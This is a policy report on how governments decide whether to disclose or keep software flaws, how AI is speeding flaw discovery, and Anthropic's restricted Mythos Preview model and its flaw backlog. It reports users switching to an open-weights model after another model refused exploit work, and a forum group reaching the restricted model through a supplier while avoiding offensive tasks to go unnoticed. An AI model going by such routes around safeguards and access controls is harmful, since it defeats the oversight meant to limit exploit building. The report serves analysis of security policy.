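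The NSA and the CIA both had large budgets and strong reasons to protect their tools, but both lost substantial collections, which were exposed within about a year of each other. A government that assumes it can keep exploits safe indefinitely needs to explain why it would do better than these agencies.

Counts of zero-days also put a rough upper limit on the visible damage from stolen exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, counted 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited before a patch was available. Stolen exploits probably account for far fewer than 90, since attackers also find or buy flaws. But the count covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, and it omits stolen exploits that attackers use after a patch is out, as the makers of WannaCry did.

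The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table omits thefts that take decades to surface or never do. Even the known delays are long compared with a 90-day embargo, and a holder that learns of a theft only after a year has lost most of the time in which a warning could have helped.

Theft is also worse than rediscovery, because a thief may get many finished exploits at once. Someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to build an exploit for it, which took Busby's researchers a median of 22 days.

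### Whether AI has made the old rates obsolete

The two rediscovery studies date from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. By August 2026 that had changed, and open-source maintainers had noticed. Willison (2026) describes the experience of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after a patch for a flaw was shared for discussion, strangers were probing a website for that flaw. Madhavapeddy said such probing normally took a few days to start.

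Madhavapeddy then gave the problem to AI agents, which found the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that an attacker could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available". Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. The security blog msuiche says it chose Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, for an attempt to rebuild an unpublished exploit in August 2026 because the American models' safeguards would have stopped the work almost immediately.

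In 2017, Ablon and Bogart reported that an experienced developer could find a flaw from a hint about which piece of code contained it, and that researchers were therefore careful about what they said. AI agents have since given many more people this ability, and the agents can monitor public code continuously.

This is a serious problem for embargoes, because a single leaked detail may now be enough for an agent to find the flaw. It also weakens the case for announcing that a flaw exists while withholding how it works, at least when the announcement identifies the faulty part of the program. Project Zero's early notices are safer, because the name of a product as large as Windows does little to help an agent find the flaw.

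Madhavapeddy's experience is weaker evidence about flaws that a holder has never mentioned to anyone, because agents had a clue in both instances and so neither was an independent rediscovery. The surge in reports to open-source projects is more relevant. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on a technology forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He judged that about three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Evidently, many more people are searching the same code and finding real problems.

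Suppose six teams search a program, and each finds 1% of its flaws. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them has found a particular secret flaw is about 6%. If AI lets each team find 5%, the chance rises to about 26%. Teams that use the same few models probably don't work independently, so they may all find some flaws and all miss others. New code tends to lower the chance of rediscovery, because it gives the teams other flaws to find.

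Google's data suggest the same. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing which types of flaws people find and how fast they find and exploit them. *Google* (Kovacs, 2026), a news report on the analysis, adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. Exploit developers value those flaws more than most others. If Busby's secrets lasted because public bug hunters were finding different types of flaws, that protection is now weaker.

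Attackers are also using AI to search for flaws. In May 2026, Google for the first time identified an attacker who had reportedly used AI to find a zero-day and turn it into a working exploit. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* reports that the company blocked the planned attack, and that state-backed groups from China and North Korea were also using AI to look for flaws.

Faster rediscovery can also help defenders. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw that an agency has been hiding, the public gets a patch and the agency loses its exploit, provided that overstretched maintainers can keep up with the reports.

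The old percentages are therefore out of date as forecasts, but nobody yet has a precise new rate. For widely used open-source programs, which agents can read in full, 13% a year is better treated as a minimum. The figures may stay accurate for longer for closed software on unusual equipment, where an agent first has to obtain a copy and a way to test it. AI probably also makes using an exploit riskier, since an agent could help a victim reconstruct it from the traces of an attack, as Symantec believes Buckeye did by hand.

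## How governments decide whether to keep a software flaw

A government that finds a flaw has to judge how long the flaw will stay secret, how much intelligence it will provide, and how much damage an attacker could do with it in the meantime. In the United States, several agencies make that judgement together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. For example, the NSA might want to spy through a flaw in a brand of router, while the Treasury might want it repaired because American banks use the same router.

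### Origins of the American process

The US government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified. The agencies that were supposed to follow it did not do so for three years. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article on the security news site Zero Day, quotes Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity. He said the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it found, and its decisions never reached the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

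This changed in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, denied the report. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and that the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" them. Daniel then published a list of questions that officials were supposed to ask, including how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get the intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before reporting it.

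The government released the 2010 charter in 2016, in response to a lawsuit. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part, that none of them clearly represented the public, and that no outside body checked their decisions. The criticism grew after attackers used EternalBlue in 2017. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a revised charter. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* lists such attacks among the reasons for the revision.

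The revised charter put the National Security Council in charge. It also shifted the emphasis from the government's interests to the public's interest in security, which takes priority unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

### From submission to decision

An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, whether it found the flaw itself or received it from a contractor or a foreign government. The agency sends a description to the NSA, which serves as the secretariat, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.

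The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five to respond. If one of them objects, specialists from both sides have another seven business days to reach agreement. If they can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

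The board can also choose an option between disclosure and silence. It can warn selected organisations, restrict how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the case every year until it chooses to disclose or the flaw becomes public. Under an emergency procedure, an agency that learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw must tell the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose.

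The charter sorts the board's considerations into four groups, which a fictional example can illustrate. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a gateway that lets employees log in to their office network from home.

| Group in the charter | What the board considers | The invented flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, what harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch | 40,000 organisations use the gateway, including 900 American hospitals, and an attacker needs no password |
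| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | What the flaw makes possible, against which targets, and whether another method would work | It opens the network of a hostile country's weapons ministry; the NSA has a slower alternative |
| Commerce | How industry would react if it learned that the government had known | The maker is an American company with many foreign customers |
| International partnerships | How other countries would react | Two allied defence ministries use the gateway |

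On Monday 2 March the NSA submits the flaw and recommends keeping it. The other agencies hear of it by Tuesday and have until 10 March to respond. Homeland Security objects because of the hospitals. Talks end on 19 March without agreement. At its next meeting, the board votes to let the NSA keep the flaw on the condition that the agency uses it only against the weapons ministry. Homeland Security could appeal but decides not to.

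In September a security company catches a ransomware gang using the flaw, and the secretariat learns of it on Monday 14 September. The members decide the next day to disclose the flaw, so the NSA has until 24 September to tell the maker. The maker hears of the flaw almost seven months after the NSA submitted it, and the hospitals still have to wait for a patch. If the security company had missed the gang, the board would not have had to review the case again until the following March.

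The board's vote in this example was defensible if outsiders rarely rediscover such flaws. Ablon and Bogart's data imply a rediscovery rate of roughly 13% a year, which means about a 7% chance that an outsider finds the flaw within six months. At 40% a year, the chance would be about 23%, and the same vote would look reckless. The charter sets no threshold for this risk and no weights for the four groups, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

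In Zero Day, Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who has also advised the government, doubts that officials can estimate the harm well, because "even the vendors themselves would have a hard time". Microsoft, for example, may know how many direct customers run a piece of faulty code, but it struggles to find out how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or bank machines.

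### The published figures

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had withheld the others for national security reasons.

The figure is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't show when each flaw was disclosed. An agency can use a flaw to spy for years, report it once it is no longer useful, and count it as released. Current and former officials told Reuters at the time that the NSA often used flaws first and told the software makers afterwards. EternalBlue would also count as a disclosure, because the NSA eventually warned Microsoft.

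The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight. Agencies have the strongest motive to keep flaws that can be exploited remotely, without a password, in widely used products, and these are also the most dangerous to the public. If the withheld 9% were mostly of this kind, they could matter more than the other 91%. Without a total, nobody outside government could tell whether 9% meant five flaws or five hundred.

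Actual numbers came a decade later, when Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* in early 2025. The single page lists 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had considered in earlier years. It does not give the number kept. Congress also requires the office to report how many of the disclosed flaws makers later patched, but the office replied that the spy agencies do not collect this information.

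The law required such figures going back to 2018. Only those for fiscal 2023 were available when Wyden published the page, and the office does not appear to have released any for other years since.

In 2023 the board disclosed ten flaws it had previously kept, along with 29 newly submitted ones. If it disclosed 91% of that year's new submissions, there were about 32 submissions, and it kept three. At that rate, the board would need more than three years to accumulate ten retained flaws. It may have been clearing out an old stock, or it may keep more than 9% of flaws when it first reviews them. The published numbers are consistent with either explanation.

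It would help to know why the board changed its mind. Moussouris points out that in earlier reviews of those ten flaws, the board must have concluded that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them. If it disclosed them because someone else had begun exploiting them, learning that would give the public better evidence of how often other attackers find flaws the government keeps secret.

### Criticisms and replies

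Agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign agency shared it under a memorandum of understanding. The argument for these exemptions is that sellers and allies would stop supplying flaws if the government told the software's maker about them. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

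The exemption for purchases is nevertheless hard to defend on security grounds. Zero Day explains that a seller insists on a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already have, and keeping those flaws secret protects the public least. An agency can also avoid review by buying a tool without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

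Critics also object to the NSA's role as secretariat. The agency handles the paperwork for a process in which it has a major stake, and a secretariat can influence decisions by how it presents cases. Defenders can point out that the secretariat has no extra vote and that the NSA has its own staff for protecting American networks. Healey and Daniel (2026) also recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted the makers to know. But the NSA kept the EternalBlue exploit for years, and no public record shows whether the board ever reviewed it.

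Voting records would help settle the matter. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public does not know how often the agencies agree, how often the agencies that attack outvote the ones that defend, or how many decisions come after an appeal.

Congress has written only the process's reporting requirement into statute, so a president can change the rest if the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Days after WannaCry, members of both parties introduced a bill that would have made the process permanent and made Homeland Security its chair, but Congress did not pass it. A policy is easier than a statute to adapt when technology changes quickly, but it is also easier to reverse without anyone noticing. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has studied the process, warned in early 2025 that the Trump administration could reverse the default, so that agencies would keep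 a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. With only one year of figures, outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

Other critics think the process discloses too much. Rob Joyce, who was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator when the revised charter came out and had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws. He called immediate disclosure of every flaw "unilateral disarmament", because criminals and rival states would keep collecting their own. He wanted such flaws in order to reach "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

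Joyce's point is a good argument against requiring disclosure of every flaw, but the charter doesn't require that. How strongly it applies in a particular case depends on whether rivals have also found the flaw. If they haven't, the United States loses a source of intelligence by reporting it, and no one else loses anything. If rivals have found it too, a patch stops both sides from using it, and the side with more computers to protect benefits more. The United States has more to gain from such a patch than most countries because its hospitals, banks and government offices run an enormous amount of commercial software.

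### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process in late November 2018, a year and two weeks after the American charter, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. GCHQ acknowledged in the announcement that it does not disclose every flaw it finds.

In Britain, too, the default is to disclose. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, gave two grounds for keeping a flaw secret. There may be an overriding intelligence case, or disclosure might leave the product's users less safe, for example if many of them could not install a patch. GCHQ reviews a decision to keep a flaw within twelve months.

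Three bodies take part in Britain's process, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw. An Equity Board then makes decisions, bringing in other departments as required. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs an oversight committee, which handles cases the board refers to it. The chairs therefore usually come from an organisation that works on cyber defence, though it is part of a spy agency. In the United States, the NSA runs the secretariat. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed the publication of Britain's process in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, but complained that nearly everyone involved came from the intelligence world. It wanted seats for industry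 and non-governmental organisations. Its members make the products with the flaws, so they would gain from earlier warnings.

Britain also has an outside inspector, which the United States lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office (IPCO) oversees the use of surveillance powers, began checking the process at the request of GCHQ's director. This role has had a legal basis since 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

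In its first inspections, in 2019, IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. But IPCO questioned how far the agency was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time, and wanted better oversight by ministers.

The combined risk of keeping many flaws can be large even when each decision looks safe. Suppose an agency keeps 20 flaws, and outsiders have a 13% chance of finding each one in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is about a 94% chance that outsiders find at least one. A thief could also steal all 20 at once. A board that considers flaws one at a time can approve 20 reasonable risks and never discuss whether the government should hold so many. The American charter requires this case-by-case approach.

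IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists oversight of the equities process among several tasks that the office has taken on without extra money, and the office's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%. IPCO gives the British public an independent judge's opinion of the process, which the American public lacks, but it doesn't publish how many flaws GCHQ keeps or discloses. The American public has figures for one year.

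At least one British disclosure is well documented. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of older versions of Windows, after the NCSC reported it. A Lawfare article described the disclosure as a chance for Americans to learn how another country handles the same problem. Like the flaw behind EternalBlue, BlueKeep could have let a program spread between machines without anyone's help. Microsoft issued patches even for Windows XP, and nothing on the scale of WannaCry followed. GCHQ gave up a flaw of the most valuable kind in this case, but one case doesn't show how it treats the flaws it most wants to keep.

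### China's reporting rule

The American and British processes apply to flaws that the state already knows about, while a Chinese regulation in force since 1 September 2021 lets the state learn of flaws that others find. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The regulation also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, or giving an unpublished one to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

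Few software makers can write, test and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the ministry receives a steady supply of working zero-days. It can use them to warn Chinese companies, but it can also pass them on. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces routes by which vulnerability reports reach the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service that runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the regulation had probably contributed to a rise in the use of zero-days by hackers based in China. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that any particular vulnerability report led to an attack.

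The Chinese government has shown that it expects early notice of software flaws. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used across the internet, and followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the volunteers who maintain the tool. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

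China's rule strengthens Joyce's case, because a rival is collecting flaws by law while American agencies debate whether to keep theirs. But it also weakens the case for keeping any particular flaw. If a researcher or company in China finds a flaw that the NSA is hiding, the Chinese state may learn of it within two days, while American users remain exposed.

### More flaws than the board can review

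The American process works only if serious flaws are scarce enough for ten departments and agencies to discuss each one. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that this has to change because AI is about to produce far more flaws than the process was designed to handle. Daniel's view carries particular weight because the White House revived the process under Daniel in 2014.

The number of publicly known flaws is already rising. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw disclosure, reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new entries in the public catalogue of known flaws in 2026, well above its original projection. Anthropic has reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source projects, while the US government disclosed 39 in fiscal 2023.

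If American agencies used AI to find 2,000 flaws a year that qualified for review, there would be about eight to review each working day. With five business days to respond to each, every agency would have about 40 cases open at any time. If the board kept 9% of the flaws, it would add 180 a year to those it must reconsider annually. Somebody would also have to check the findings before the board reviewed them. According to *Policy Pulse*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that only one of five flaws that an Anthropic model had identified in it deserved a catalogue entry. Five cases are too few to give a general error rate, but many false alarms would leave the board less time for the dangerous flaws.

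Delay also does more harm. Annual review made some sense when half of Busby's exploits lasted more than five years. If AI agents can find the same flaw within months, the board may decide in March to keep a flaw secret that several other groups have found by August. The board will learn this only if somebody catches them using it.

Disclosing more flaws would ease the board's work. An agency could send every flaw to the software's maker unless it asked for an exception within a few days, and the board would then review only the few that an agency wanted to keep. But disclosing a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a patch. The White House has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI finds (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026), but the maintainers who must write the patches are already behind. American spy agencies don't record whether the flaws they disclose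 get fixed, so they couldn't tell whether faster disclosure was making anyone safer.

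## Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept from general release

The American and British equities processes bind only governments. A company whose AI model finds thousands of flaws has no such process and decides for itself whom to tell. Anthropic made that decision on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company then had to protect both the model and the secrecy of the flaws it had found. Outsiders reportedly gained access to the model the same day. Most of the flaws were still unpublished seven months later.

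### The announcement

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities), including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. Maintainers had already patched the flaws in these three examples.

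Anthropic worried most about what the model could do after it found a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for such attacks in the evening and had working ones by morning. The professionals Busby described took a median of 22 days to build an exploit.

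Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical description published with the announcement, attributes the decision largely to these abilities. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the decision. Outsiders therefore could not point to a published threshold that would oblige Anthropic to withhold its next model from general release. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

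In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi mentions the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because the company was unsure how people would misuse it.

Anthropic let some organisations use Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

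Outside testers confirmed that the model was unusually capable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The institute also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

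*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, later combined the results of about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large lead for one model, but it is also a rough forecast of how soon ordinary progress would produce others like it.

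### Two weeks of unauthorised use

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. They got in through a system Anthropic keeps for outside suppliers and did not need to break into Anthropic's own network. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, one member worked for a contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from another company's data leak.

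The account comes mainly from one unnamed person, but the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's system or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The outsiders appear to have gained only the use of the model, and nobody has reported a theft of the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut the group off, but its members would keep what they had already learned. If they had asked for an exploit for an unpatched flaw, they could have kept that too.

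SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Discord group with access to Mythos avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. This is not very comforting, since it implies that the users could have done more. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports the group's claim that it used the model to build simple websites. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which would mean that the weakness was not limited to Mythos.

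It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The two-week delay was short compared with the CIA's 11 months, but this case became known only because a group member talked to a journalist. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The ease of the access makes that plausible, but Lindner offered no direct evidence.

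Lindner also thought that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk grows with the number of organisations. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 2% chance of letting an outsider in over a few months, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. With 200 organisations, the chance is 98%. Restricting access can keep the number of unauthorised users small and make them easier to cut off, but a developer should not expect the number to stay at zero.

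Publicity may have encouraged people to seek unauthorized access to the model. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to get in. The model's existence had already leaked when Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. But Anthropic could hardly have recruited 50 partners and warned everyone else to prepare without saying that the model existed.

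### The flaws as a separate secret

The flaws that Mythos Preview found would be dangerous even in the hands of someone who had never used the model. A thief who stole a list of them, with instructions for reproducing each one, could skip the search. Keeping the flaws secret also depends partly on restricting access to the model, because a person who gets the model can use it to find some of the same flaws again.

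Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for possible flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the ones that look most serious, judge how severe they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some possible flaws to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

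Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
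| Known to be patched | 629 |

Most of the 5,087 reports in the table skipped the outside review, so they are not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. Only 1,862 findings went through review and then to a maintainer. That leaves up to 4,147 that the firms judged to be real but that Anthropic had not reported by that route. Other people had already reported some of these flaws. Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report the rest any faster.

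About 28,000 more candidates had apparently been neither reviewed nor reported. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, and if that rate held for the rest, about 27,000 would be real flaws. The true number may well be lower, because the firms start with the candidates that look most serious, and the others could include more false alarms.

The models' severity ratings are useful but imperfect. The firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, and usually lowered the rest to high. Anthropic says this is because the firms take account of each project's own rules for rating severity. A maintainer who received the unchecked reports would still find many flaws rated "critical" that could be fixed after others.

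### What the hashes prove

Anthropic's published hashes let outsiders check later what it knew and when. Changing even one comma in a text produces a completely different hash, so the company can't secretly revise a finding afterwards.

Suppose that on 1 June Anthropic writes up a flaw in a program for home routers and publishes the date and the write-up's hash, a string of letters and digits. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, it adds the severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends in September, it names the program and releases the write-up. Anyone can then compute the hash of the released text. If it matches the June hash, Anthropic must have had that exact text by then.

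The method would also expose delay. If criminals had attacked home routers through the flaw in July, the public could work out that Anthropic already knew of it and ask when the maintainer learned of it. Outsiders can't check the American equities process this way, since it publishes at most a yearly total.

The proof has gaps. The "date committed" beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a sceptic should rely only on dated copies of the page. A hash cannot prove that a finding is real or that nobody else knew about it. It also provides no evidence about flaws that are not on the list, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, about 19% of the candidates. Anthropic lists findings that it has reported or plans to report, and it has made no public commitment for the other candidates.

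### Why so few flaws have patches

The 629 known patches are about 12% of the 5,087 reports. False alarms explain little of why this share is so low. If the unreviewed reports were as accurate as the reviewed ones, about 4,900 would describe real flaws, and maintainers would have patched 13% of those. If half of the unreviewed reports were wrong, the share would rise only to 18%.

Many reports were old enough for maintainers to have patched them, though some were too recent. By its update of 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers at least 1,484 reports, including 1,129 without review and at least 355 serious ones after review. All of these were more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these early reports and none to the thousands that followed, only 42% of the early reports would have been patched. Unannounced fixes could raise that share by an unknown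 amount.

The remaining explanation is that maintainers don't have enough time. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably leaves out flaws that hadn't been patched yet.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, more than two-fifths as many as 680 open-source projects are known to have patched in total. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that searches their code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a business can change its own code immediately, while an open-source volunteer has to receive a report, check it and coordinate a release.

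Anthropic's open-source counts leave out the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The 12% figure doesn't cover the partners' flaws, and there is no public total for how many of them have been patched.

### The case for the head start

Anthropic restricted the model so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". Such access helps only if the defenders use the time, and several evidently did. Besides Mozilla's repairs, the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. These improvements reach anyone who uses the products.

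Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and publishing its test results. Anthropic disclosed far more about Mythos than the NSA did about EternalBlue. Companies that were not partners could read what the model could do and start looking for flaws with the tools they had. Rival developers and attackers could also learn what was possible, but other laboratories were already working in this direction. OpenAI offered its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week later, too soon to have built it in response.

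The restriction disadvantaged the defenders it left out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. A regional hospital or small water company outside the programme had to hope that its suppliers had access.

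The list was also mostly private. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access two weeks after the launch, although the NSA was already using the model. Four Comcast employees argue in an essay for Aspen Digital that no single company understands enough industries to choose well. They add that early access gives firms a commercial advantage over rivals, and that a firm left out cannot tell whether the reason was its level of risk or its lack of connections. Comcast had an interest in the matter because no communications company was among the named launch partners.

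They propose public rules on who qualifies, what partners must do in return, who goes first, who coordinates the process and who enforces it. Such rules would make favouritism easier to detect, but they might take too long to establish. Coordinated disclosure began in the late 1980s and took years to become an international standard, whereas Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months of June 2026. A developer could meet part of the objection immediately by publishing its criteria for choosing partners and the names of those that agree to be named.

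### The case against holding so many flaws

A private company, Anthropic, now also knows of thousands of unpatched flaws through Project Glasswing and the search of open-source code. Busby's collection, gathered over 14 years, contained 207 exploits. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because nobody has built an attack for most of the flaws Anthropic found, but a model like Mythos Preview makes building one much easier.

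Anthropic's policy is to report the flaws, and unlike a spy agency, it has no declared plan to use them. The danger comes from theft and from the delay. Anthropic, six security firms and hundreds of projects share details of the findings, and the unauthorised use of the model in April shows that a supplier can be the weak point. Nobody has reported a leak of the findings themselves.

Reporting every flaw at once would shorten the time Anthropic holds them and let maintainers decide which to tackle first, but it would not get them fixed. Paying for repairs would be a more direct remedy. Anthropic's $4 million in donations comes to less than $800 for each report it had sent by November. The donations are also small compared with the $100 million in credits, although partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws.

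Anthropic could search less until maintainers catch up, which would spare the volunteers but protect users only if attackers also searched less. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance briefing to which more than 250 security leaders contributed. They saw the main difficulty as deciding which flaws pose a real risk and fixing those before someone builds an exploit. A short list of checked, serious flaws helps maintainers do this more than a long list of possible ones.

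### Whether the danger was real

Critics also doubted that the model was dangerous enough to justify withholding it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of it "fear-based marketing". The timing made the charge more plausible. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that withholding the model could benefit the company in the long run. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had just restricted access to a cybersecurity model of its own.

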